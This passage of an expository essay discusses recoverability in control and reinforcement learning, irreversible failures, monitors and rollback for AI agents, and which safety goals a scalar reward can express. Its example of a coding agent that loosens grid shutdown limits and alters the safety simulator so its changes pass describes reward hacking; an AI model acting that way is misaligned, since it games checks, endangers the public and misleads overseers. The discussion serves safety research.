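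Working outwards from Normal identifies the recoverable states and ensures that a repaired grid can also stay safe. The first round adds A overloaded and B overloaded, because each has an action that leads to Normal. The second round adds Both overloaded, and the third adds Surge coming. A fourth round adds nothing, so Cascade and Blackout are irrecoverable. The number of the round that adds a state is also the fewest actions it needs to reach Normal, so with a deadline of one step, Both overloaded would be irrecoverable too.

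In Cascade, the grid can no longer be saved even though the lights are still on. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) warn in *Safe Value Functions* that avoiding failed states at each step is therefore not enough to keep a controller safe. The controller must also avoid states from which failure is certain.

### When trying things out removes the way back

The backward calculation assumes that the controller can identify the current state. If the controller receives only the total, the same calculation can be applied to sets of states that it cannot distinguish, such as A overloaded and B overloaded. A set counts as recoverable only if a single action works in every state in it. This pair is not recoverable, although each state is recoverable on its own, and the bound of one half applies.

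A controller with the same scalar sensor can always repair the system when both A and B are overloaded, even though that state is two steps from safety. It can identify the state from the reading of 20, and after relieving A, it can attribute the remaining 10 to B. However, it cannot always repair a state only one step from safety if it starts there.

The failure occurs only with both the shared reading, which forces the controller to guess, and the absorbing state, which makes a wrong guess irreversible. If either is removed, the grid recovers.

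The same difficulty affects learning in general. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call its simplest form the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know in advance which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. A vector reward would not help, because any reward arrives after the choice.

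Plaut and colleagues note that most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can make up for any error later. Some work does this by periodically returning the agent to the start. Some compares the agent only with what was still possible after its mistakes, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful. Other work gives the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster.

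Their own solution is a mentor who, when asked, shows the agent what they would do in the current state. The agent asks when a state is unlike those it has seen, and otherwise uses what it has learned from similar states. Under standard assumptions, both its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking fall to zero over time, without resets and with infinitely many possible states. The guarantee can be slow to take effect. If a state has $n$ dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

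### Learning to keep a way back

An agent that already knows how the grid behaves still needs a reward that favors avoiding Blackout. If the reward is minus the total overload, Blackout earns zero, the highest possible value, because dead lines carry no current. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $p$ when the system fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty, and any larger one, will always keep an optimal controller inside the viability kernel while it does its task as well as safety permits.

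After discounting, the penalty must still outweigh whatever the agent gains by risking failure. Suppose a shortcut adds 5 to the return but makes failure certain ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size, so it must exceed about 14.3 to outweigh the gain. Designers often cannot calculate this minimum, but they can choose a generous value.

This result counts against the irrecoverability claim when the scalar is used to state the goal of never failing. Whether a reward can express the goal of always being able to return is a separate question. The theorem also describes a controller that is already optimal, in a system without randomness, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error may have to fail to discover the penalty.

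Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed several methods to reduce the number of such failures. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to return the system to its starting condition. Before the task policy takes each action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed.

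In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. With a simulated robot that pushes a puck, the method eventually performed as well as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. Some were still needed because an untrained reset policy misjudges some states. The agent also could not be sure that a state was irreversible. It assumed so after a set number of failed resets, although a better policy might have escaped.

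*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gave the agent recorded examples of failures before it started, from which it learned to estimate the probability of a future constraint violation. A separate recovery policy took over when an action looked too risky. In simulation, the method traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and on a physical robot it did so 3 times more efficiently. Because a violation ends the episode, the recovery policy acts only before a constraint is broken, so the results are evidence about avoiding violations rather than recovering from them.

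In both methods, the agent uses a single number to decide whether to hand over control. This works because the number estimates the chance of getting back or of failing, which total overload does not measure.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, took a different approach and penalised the agent for closing off possibilities. They define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as 1 if the agent can certainly get there, and less if the journey is long or uncertain. The penalty compares the present state $x$ with a baseline $b$, the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing:

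$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\}$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all $N$ states. An earlier penalty measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant had a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this incentive.

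The average is less sensitive to the amount of damage than it looks. Suppose the states differ only in which vases are broken, and ignore how long it takes to reach each state. Breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable, which adds 0.5 to the average. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so becoming unable to reach a blackout counts as much as becoming unable to reach normal operation. Like total overload, the average is a single number, so it doesn't show which states have become unreachable.

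Later work has pursued the same aim with different methods. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a generalisation of relative reachability that measures how well an agent could still pursue other goals. It replaces the penalty's fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, and guarantees limits on the rate of violations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a method from 2021 that uses the order in which observations usually occur to learn which actions are reversible.

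How far an agent built on a language model can recover depends largely on what has to be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs, which developers can always roll back by deleting part of its context, from its effects on the world, which they can only partly reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies actions, before they run, as exactly restorable, compensable, hard to recover from or irreversible. It argues that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act unsupervised, because the agent also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested way to do so that preserves later work.

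Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects such as payments was even rarer. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that restoring a saved copy of an agent brought back its old behaviour, while asking a model to write an undo did not. The two tests used different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Neither method could take back answers that users had already received.

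### Detecting a failure without repairing it

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested detection and repair separately. An agent worked for 30 steps on questions that require several pieces of evidence, using a search tool to retrieve passages. From step 5 onward, Or made the tool search for the answer to a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant passages.

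A monitor compared each passage with the agent's prediction and averaged the mismatch over the last three steps. When this drift score passed a threshold set during normal operation, the controller attempted a repair. It could switch to a fallback for the search tool, change how strongly new evidence affected the agent, or roll the agent back towards an earlier state. A repair met Or's criterion for success if the score fell to 85% of the threshold or lower.

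The monitor detected instability in 79% of 120 episodes, on average about eight steps after the fault began. The controller repaired 3% of those, or about three episodes. Or then removed one repair mechanism at a time:

| Controller | Episodes with instability detected | Share of those repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All mechanisms | 79% | 3% |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% |
| Without control over the effect of new evidence | 100% | 19% |
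| Without tool fallback | 78% | 0% |

The last row indicates that the fault was in the search tool. The tool kept returning irrelevant passages, and the agent could not correct that by revising its own beliefs.

Or attributes the low repair rate to the prevalence of irrecoverable conditions. The other rows make this doubtful, because controllers with fewer mechanisms repaired more episodes under the same fault. Some of the failures must therefore have been recoverable by Or's own measure. Or also credits rollback with making recovery more frequent, although the repair rate rose when Or removed rollback.

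However, that measure can be misleading, because an agent that adapts to the wrong passages also lowers its drift score. Agents without a repair mechanism did this while moving further from the original question. Some of the 19% may be such cases.

The drift score is a scalar and does not identify the faulty component. But the controller could already switch away from the search tool, and Or did not test separate scores for separate components. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a vector of scores would have raised the repair rate.

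Nagaraj and Lee (2026) conclude from their model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that the probability of a system eventually suffering an irreversible failure is the same under every runtime policy, and that only measures taken in advance can lower it. This result depends on assuming that runtime control cannot affect when irreversible events happen. The assumption is reasonable for a monitor that reacts afterwards, but it does not fit the reset method of Eysenbach and colleagues, which checks an action before the agent takes it.

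### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

An agent may also lead a system into disaster because it is good at pursuing the wrong goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this tends to happen when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent taking random actions probably wouldn't get any change accepted.

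In the formal model, the designer has a true reward function $r^*$, and the agent maximises a proxy $\hat{r}$ with full knowledge of its environment. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two benchmarks. The first is a baseline value, the best an agent can expect if it acts without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The second is the true value $\overline{V}$ that results from skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be far lower. The baseline value resembles the do-nothing baseline of Krakovna and colleagues, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it measures performance, whereas work on side effects measures change from a baseline.

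To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The last factor measures how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing an unrelated goal, where $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of that result. The factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity $p_{\text{att}}$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. It appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they must identify many safe ones.

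With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2 = 0.01$, the last factor is about 2.3 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is easy to supply, so the conclusion depends on much more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

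The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences don't work this way, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays huge, because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. But this theorem still assumes that the values of different groups are independent, and that assumption is the most open to objection.

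The argument does not depend on the objective being scalar. "Scalar" means one number per outcome, so a reward function over a billion outcomes already contains a billion numbers. Replacing each number with a vector adds no information about what the designer wants unless the designer supplies more. In Marklund and colleagues' simplified case, the proof assumes only that the agent uses what the designer communicated to select an outcome. The proof would still hold if the designer communicated a vector, whatever rule the agent used to choose between outcomes.

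The argument assumes that the objective is wrong, that it scores outcomes, and that the agent is capable enough to exploit the errors. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very poor proxy can improve on uninformed action if the agent optimises it weakly enough and some uninformed policies are better than others. They also note that many deployed systems have stopped learning and do not explicitly maximise any objective, so whether the result applies to them is an open question.

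It also depends on the objective being fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could keep updating the objective as they watch the agent act, though they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. On the grid, operators who notice the loosened limits early can restore them and change the objective, but if a blackout has already destroyed equipment, changing the objective will not bring that equipment back.

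## Which goals a scalar reward can express

A fixed objective can also be the right one. A designer who wants a grid controller to recover from failures can express that goal with a scalar reward of 1 whenever an action leaves the grid in the safe set and 0 otherwise. In the seven-state grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in Normal forever earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From A overloaded, relieving A also earns 10, while relieving B earns 0. The best possible return is 9 from Both overloaded, 8.1 from Surge coming, and 0 from Cascade and Blackout.

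The best return is positive in exactly the states from which the grid can recover. This holds in any system without randomness, because only policies that re-enter the safe set earn any reward. An agent that knows the state and maximises this reward therefore recovers wherever recovery is possible. This is true for any number of constraints, because the safe set requires all of them to hold.

When repairs have random outcomes, discounting can favour a fast repair over a reliable one. Suppose one repair takes a single step but causes a blackout one time in ten, and another takes three steps and always works. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fast repair has an expected return of 9 and the reliable one 8.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reliable repair has the higher expected return, about 98 against 90. A designer who cares only about recovering before a deadline can instead give a single undiscounted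 reward of 1 when the grid first recovers in time. The expected return is then the probability of timely recovery. This works only if the state includes the time left, as the overload counters do.

### What it means to express a goal

Whether scalar rewards can express every goal depends on what "express" means. The weakest standard requires only that the desired policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that by this standard a scalar can express any task whose desired policy always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. But the designer must then know the right repair for every state in advance, which leaves little need for a learning agent.

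Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies in the designer's order. They require this because training on a hard problem rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward therefore has to score an agent that repairs 60% of failures above one that repairs 40%, even if neither is close to optimal.

Abel and colleagues consider several standards, including one between these two. Under it, the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. In one of their counterexamples, the system never enters a certain state, so two policies that differ only in what they would do there earn the same return, and no reward can separate them. This matters for recovery because, if a rare fault never occurs, a controller that would repair it earns the same return as an otherwise identical one that would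 make it worse.

Bowling and colleagues treat this as a problem with the stated preference, because the two policies produce identical histories. Operators may still reasonably care how a controller would handle a fault that has not happened yet. They can make the reward depend on how the controller handles the fault by starting some training runs in the faulty state. A vector reward would need the same change, since its totals would also be identical for both policies.

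### Goals that depend on earlier actions

Suppose the grid alternates between a day shift and a night shift, and in each shift the controller relieves line A or line B. The operators want it to relieve each line once every 24 hours, in either order. The state records only which shift it is.

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the total discounted reward from all day shifts if the controller relieves A or B by day, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the same for the night shifts. There are four deterministic policies:

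| By day | By night | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | $x_A + y_B$ |
| B | A | Yes | $x_B + y_A$ |
| A | A | No | $x_A + y_A$ |
| B | B | No | $x_B + y_B$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $x_A + x_B + y_A + y_B$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state.

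Abel and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a deterministic reward. It concerns only the returns a reward gives to finished policies, not how the reward affects learning. Within those limits, inexpressible tasks seem to be common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

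They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. This matters to designers who do not know exactly where the agent will work. For example, a reward that specifies the right repairs on one network may be wrong on another with the same states and actions.

The problem with the two shifts disappears if the state also records which line the controller relieved last. The designer can then give a scalar reward of 1 whenever the controller switches lines. Both acceptable policies receive the maximum reward, and a policy that always relieves the same line receives none.

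### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
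2. Transitivity: a designer who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: a designer who prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each with the same chance of Z.
4. Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1.

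If $u$ is the value of a history, $t$ a first step and $h$ what follows, the fifth axiom leads to the formula

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount $\gamma(t)$ may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers more than the usual fixed discount. The first step can weaken or erase a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it. In the shift example, the operators' preference does reverse, because they want the controller to relieve B by night if it relieved A by day, and to relieve A by night if it relieved B by day.

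The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give every complete history a single value, and the designer can then set the reward at each step to the change in that value. A goal that violates only the fifth axiom therefore needs just one reward, but that reward must be able to depend on earlier events, which is why adding memory solved the problem with the shifts.

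### Weighted sums and balanced repairs

A scalar reward can fail for a different reason when a goal has several objectives. Suppose a controller has three repair plans. Plan A lowers line A's loading by 10 points, plan B lowers line B's by 10, and the shared plan lowers each by 4. Their returns for the two lines are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

If line A has a weight of $w$ and line B has a weight of $1-w$, the plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of the first two scores is 5 or more, so the shared plan never scores highest. Vamplew and colleagues object to this limitation of weighted sums.

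However, a controller that tosses a coin between plan A and plan B achieves (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) for both lines. If the operators care only about averages over many evenings, the weighted sum correctly rules out the shared plan. Randomly mixing plans A and B can achieve any average on the line segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and (4, 4) lies below that segment.

The shared plan is best only if every run has to be balanced. Suppose each line is 4 points over its limit. The shared plan then brings both lines back within their limits every evening, while the coin toss always leaves one overloaded. Maximising the smaller of the two average returns favours the coin toss, which scores 5 against the shared plan's 4. Taking the smaller return in each run and maximising the average of those favours the shared plan, which scores 4 against the coin toss's 0. *On The Expressivity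 of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats these as different ways of specifying a goal.

Skalse and Abate prove that a goal that ranks policies by several expected returns is equivalent to one Markov reward only if some weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. A scalar reward therefore can't always express the goal of maximising the smaller of two expected returns. Under any scalar reward, a coin toss between two equally good plans is as good as either of them. But suppose plan A has expected returns of 10 and 0, and plan B has 0 and 10. The smaller expected return is 0 for each plan and 5 for a coin toss between them, so this goal ranks the coin toss above both plans.

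Their theorem also rules out strict priorities between objectives, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. It does not rule out the recovery goal. A reward of 1 for reaching the safe set gives the shared plan 1 and the other plans 0 when each line is 4 points over. That reward depends on the final loadings, which contain more information than the expected relief on each line. Skalse and Abate's result is therefore a strong objection to adding up objectives with fixed weights, but a weaker one to scalar rewards in general.

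### Priorities and large weights

Operators may want a strict priority, such as keeping expected overload as low as possible and using cost only to break ties. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because it works like alphabetical order. In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued score can represent such a preference when the quantities vary continuously.

Suppose a goal ranks outcomes by overload first and uses repair cost only to break ties. No scalar score can express this goal if overload can be any real number from 0 to 1 and a repair is either cheap or expensive. At each level of overload, the cheap repair must score higher than the expensive one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because any reduction in overload outweighs any difference in cost. Each gap contains a rational number, so every level of overload would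 need a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational numbers.

The result matters less for choosing a policy in a finite problem. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so their expected overloads have a smallest nonzero difference. Suppose that difference is 0.5 and the policies' expected costs differ by at most 100. If each unit of overload counts for more than 200 units of cost, no saving can make up for the smallest increase in overload. The best policy under the weighted sum is then also best under the priority order.

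The weights still rank some other policies wrongly. With a weight of 201, a policy that saves one unit of cost by adding 0.001 to the expected overload scores better, although the priority order ranks it lower. Randomising the policy can make this increase arbitrarily small, so no finite weight ranks every pair correctly. Bowling and colleagues recount that Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions, which can represent strict priorities. Engineers often build a priority order directly into the controller.

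### Constraints that call for a coin toss

Weights can fail to pick out even the best policy when the goal includes a constraint on averages. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

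A policy that chooses between its two options by coin toss spends a third of its time at each location, which is optimal. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current location always goes from the base to the same site, so it never visits the other one.

Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step at site 1 or site 2 earns $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$. If one site earns more than the other, the agent should never visit the one that earns less. If both earn the same amount, alternating between the base and a single site beats the coin toss when that amount is below 1, and staying at one site forever beats it when the amount is above 1. The coin toss is optimal only when all three places earn 1, but then every policy is optimal, including those that violate the constraints, so no fixed weighting singles out the right behaviour.

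The agent can use memory instead of randomness. If it repeats the cycle base, site 1, site 1, base, site 2, site 2, it also spends a third of its time in each place. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply the memory by adding the weights to the state. The weight on a site rises while the agent is behind on its quota there and falls when it is ahead. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets every constraint in the long run, with a reward close to the best possible. The weights have to keep changing during operation, because freezing them at any point would give the agent a fixed weighting again.

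Constraints on averages also violate the independence axiom, as an example from Bowling and colleagues shows. Each outcome is written here as (output, safety margin), and the designer wants high average output but requires an average margin of at least zero. Option X is an even chance of (1, −1) or (0, 1), which averages (0.5, 0). Option Y is (1, −1) for certain, which breaks the constraint, so the designer prefers X. When each option is mixed evenly with a certain (0, 1), the X mixture averages (0.25, 0.5) and the Y mixture averages (0.5, 0). Both meet the constraint, and the Y mixture has the higher output, so the designer now prefers Y.

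Skalse and Abate describe a 2022 proof by Miura that constraints can express strictly more tasks than a single Markov reward. A task here is a division of policies into good and bad. Constraints express the task if the good policies are exactly those that meet them, and a Markov reward expresses it if the good policies are exactly the optimal ones.

In the two-shift example, the operators can require the controller to relieve A at least once and at most once a day on average. Both acceptable policies satisfy these constraints and both unacceptable ones violate them, without any memory in the state. But a controller that tosses a coin in every shift also satisfies them, even though it relieves the same line twice on half of all days. If the operators need both lines relieved every day, including the last action in the state works better than adding a second reward.

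### Risk and the ability to return

A designer may also prefer a reliable policy to one that does better on average. In Skalse and Abate's example, a certain return of 5 may be preferable to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function, because if two rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

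The reason is again memory. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward may exist if only some trajectories are possible, but finding it would require detailed knowledge of the environment.

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their leading example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. They prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment if the task really depends on what is possible.

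In the seven-state grid, the designer could list the states from which the grid cannot recover, Cascade and Blackout, and penalise both. If engineers later install a breaker that makes Cascade repairable, the penalty on Cascade becomes wrong. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward that depends on such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because the designer has to analyse the environment before the agent can learn about it.

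Their objection is weaker when the agent will need the way back. An optimal agent that earns 1 for every step in the safe set avoids Cascade, since no reward can follow it. Once the breaker is in place, an agent that learns the new dynamics will find that Cascade can lead back to safety, and the reward doesn't have to change. The designer specifies the outcome, and the agent works out what is reachable.

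This does not work for options that the agent has no reason to use. Suppose the operators want to be able to restore the grid's original wiring, and the agent finds a different arrangement that is permanently safe but cannot be undone. The safe-set reward is the same whether or not the original wiring can be restored, so the agent has no reason to preserve that option. A reachability measure, such as the one Krakovna and colleagues use, would register the loss, but calculating the measure requires a model of what the environment allows.

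### Putting the record into the state

Memory solved the problems with the shifts and the two sites, and it is also the general response to many of these theorems. State augmentation adds a record of relevant history to the state, so that a reward on the larger state can depend on the past. For example, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and lowers the reward when that cost exceeds a limit.

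Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply the idea to tasks that never end. They add a running total $z$ of constraint violation, which falls when the agent does better than the constraint requires. If $z'$ is the total after the next action, the new reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero while the total violation is zero or negative. Above zero it rises slowly at first, then more steeply, and finally at a constant rate. The same action is therefore penalized more when it adds to a larger violation, up to a limit. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent's total reward is its original total minus $\Phi$ of the final violation.

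Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation and the shortfall in reward both grow no faster than roughly the square root of time. Running four times as long roughly doubles the bound on total violation, and so roughly halves the bound on the average violation per step. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known reward and constraint functions, and a known margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. The agent still has to learn how its actions change the state.

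The guarantee covers total violation, which is weaker than guaranteeing recovery after each failure. Because the running total can go below zero, a long period of good behaviour can offset later violations. A grid that stayed well inside its limits all year could then overload a line for some time without penalty. Operators who need every overload repaired within three steps have to record how long the current overload has lasted instead.

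Augmentation also enlarges the state and requires the designer to know what to record. More expressive ways of specifying goals have drawbacks too. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms by the policy rankings each can express. These include reward machines, which use a small automaton to track progress and set the current reward, and linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always, eventually, be in the safe set". Each of these two can express some task that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the formalisms at the top of their ordering are too general to optimise in practice, and conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

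### Keeping a body in balance

Homeostasis, the regulation of bodily variables such as temperature and hydration around set points, is a hard test of this reply. An animal has several needs at once, and too much of something can be as harmful as too little. Biologists also describe homeostasis as a system that has to recover from disturbances.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show how one number can handle it. They add a "stock" to the state, which is a list of running totals with one entry for each need. A function $f$ then scores the list by its distance from the set points. Without discounting, the reward is the improvement in that score:

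$$\tilde R_{t+1} = f(C_{t+1}) - f(C_t)$$

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food, and $f$ is minus the straight-line distance from the set point. The distance is 5. If the animal drinks 3 units, the distance falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If it then eats 4 units, the distance falls to 0 and the reward is 4. If the animal eats first, the reward is 2 for eating and 3 for drinking. The total is 5 either way, but the reward for drinking depends on how hungry the animal is. If the animal had enough water but was still 4 units short of food, drinking 3 more units would give a reward of −1. No fixed reward per unit of water could produce all three values for drinking.

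Keramati and Gutkin designed such a reward in 2011 to model animal motivation, and Ávila Pires and colleagues derive it from a general theorem. When rewards are discounted, the theorem requires that rescaling the stock rescales the score in a consistent way, and that small changes in the stock cause only proportionately small changes in the score. Straight-line distance meets both conditions. However, the stock in their discounted version grows at every step to offset the discount, so an animal would get thirstier in proportion to how thirsty it already was, even if it lost no water.

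Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that scalar reward fails for living things. They accept that a drive function can combine several needs into one number and that the state can account for changes in how much each need matters, so they do not dispute the water and food example. They base their objection on two of the axioms.

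Hamidi and Deacon first dispute completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, and they see no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. They conclude that survival through replication and the creation of new niches does not rank all outcomes, so no scalar reward can represent it. This may be a fair description of evolution, but it has little bearing on a single animal or controller choosing its next action, which can rank its own options by whether it survives.

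The second objection concerns independence. Hamidi and Deacon treat each drive as a minimum requirement because bodily variables have lethal limits. They give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget, and cite Bowling and colleagues' result that constraints can reverse preferences. They are right about budgets. If an animal may accept up to a 5% chance of death and must otherwise gather as much food as possible, the constraint applies to an average over possible futures. A dangerous option that exceeds the limit alone can therefore become acceptable when mixed with a safe one.

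But an animal dies when a variable crosses a lethal limit in its actual life, so death can be treated as a state with a heavy penalty. Minimising the chance of death satisfies the independence axiom, and so does trading that chance against food at a fixed rate. Hamidi and Deacon are right about goals that set a budget for average risk, but lethal limits alone do not prevent a scalar reward from expressing a goal.

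Ávila Pires and colleagues identify a related goal that a scalar reward cannot express even when the state includes a stock. The goal scores a policy 1 if its total is certain not to fall below zero, and 0 otherwise. A policy with a 1% risk of failure therefore scores the same as one with a 50% risk. An even mixture of a safe policy and an unsafe one scores 0, but any expected reward would give the mixture a value halfway between the two. Their method can still optimise this goal over a finite number of steps.

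For choosing a policy, however, a penalty of 1 for ending below zero works almost as well as the all-or-nothing goal of having no risk of doing so. If some policy carries no risk, minimising the expected penalty finds one. If every policy carries some risk, they are all equally bad under the all-or-nothing goal, but minimising the expected penalty still selects the least risky, as most operators would want.

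Learning such goals is harder than representing them. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent on a four-by-four grid with a two-part reward for time and points, though they did not train one on homeostasis with several needs. When the limit allowed the agent to lose 7 points, the best route took three steps. The agent averaged 3.4 steps with a weight of 50 on breaking the limit and about 6 with a weight of 500, although the change should have made little difference to an optimal agent. They suspect that the larger weight magnified small errors in the agent's predictions. If so, the large weights that can reproduce a priority order in theory may make a learned controller too cautious.

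Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained an agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong. Its average error was below 0.3 points for targets from −4 to 2, but it averaged only 2.26 when the target was 4. Because the state included a running total, the agent had to practise with many different totals, and ordinary play did not provide enough variety. The researchers therefore changed the totals in recorded games to create more training examples, and could not reproduce their results without this step.

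## Accepting or rejecting repairs by a single score

A reward of 1 for entering the safe set specifies the goal of recovery exactly, but it is a poor test for accepting individual actions. A gate that accepts an action only if the next state earns 1 rejects every repair that takes more than one step. For example, when both lines of the seven-state grid are overloaded, relieving either one leads to a state that still earns 0. The gate rejects both actions, so the grid stays overloaded even though two steps would bring it into the safe set.

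A gate for recovery has to accept some actions that leave the system in violation, so it needs a rule for telling progress from harm. The obvious rule is to accept any action that does not raise the total overload. Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with one that checks every line separately, so their experiment is the most direct test of the irrecoverability claim.

### A gate that steers a search

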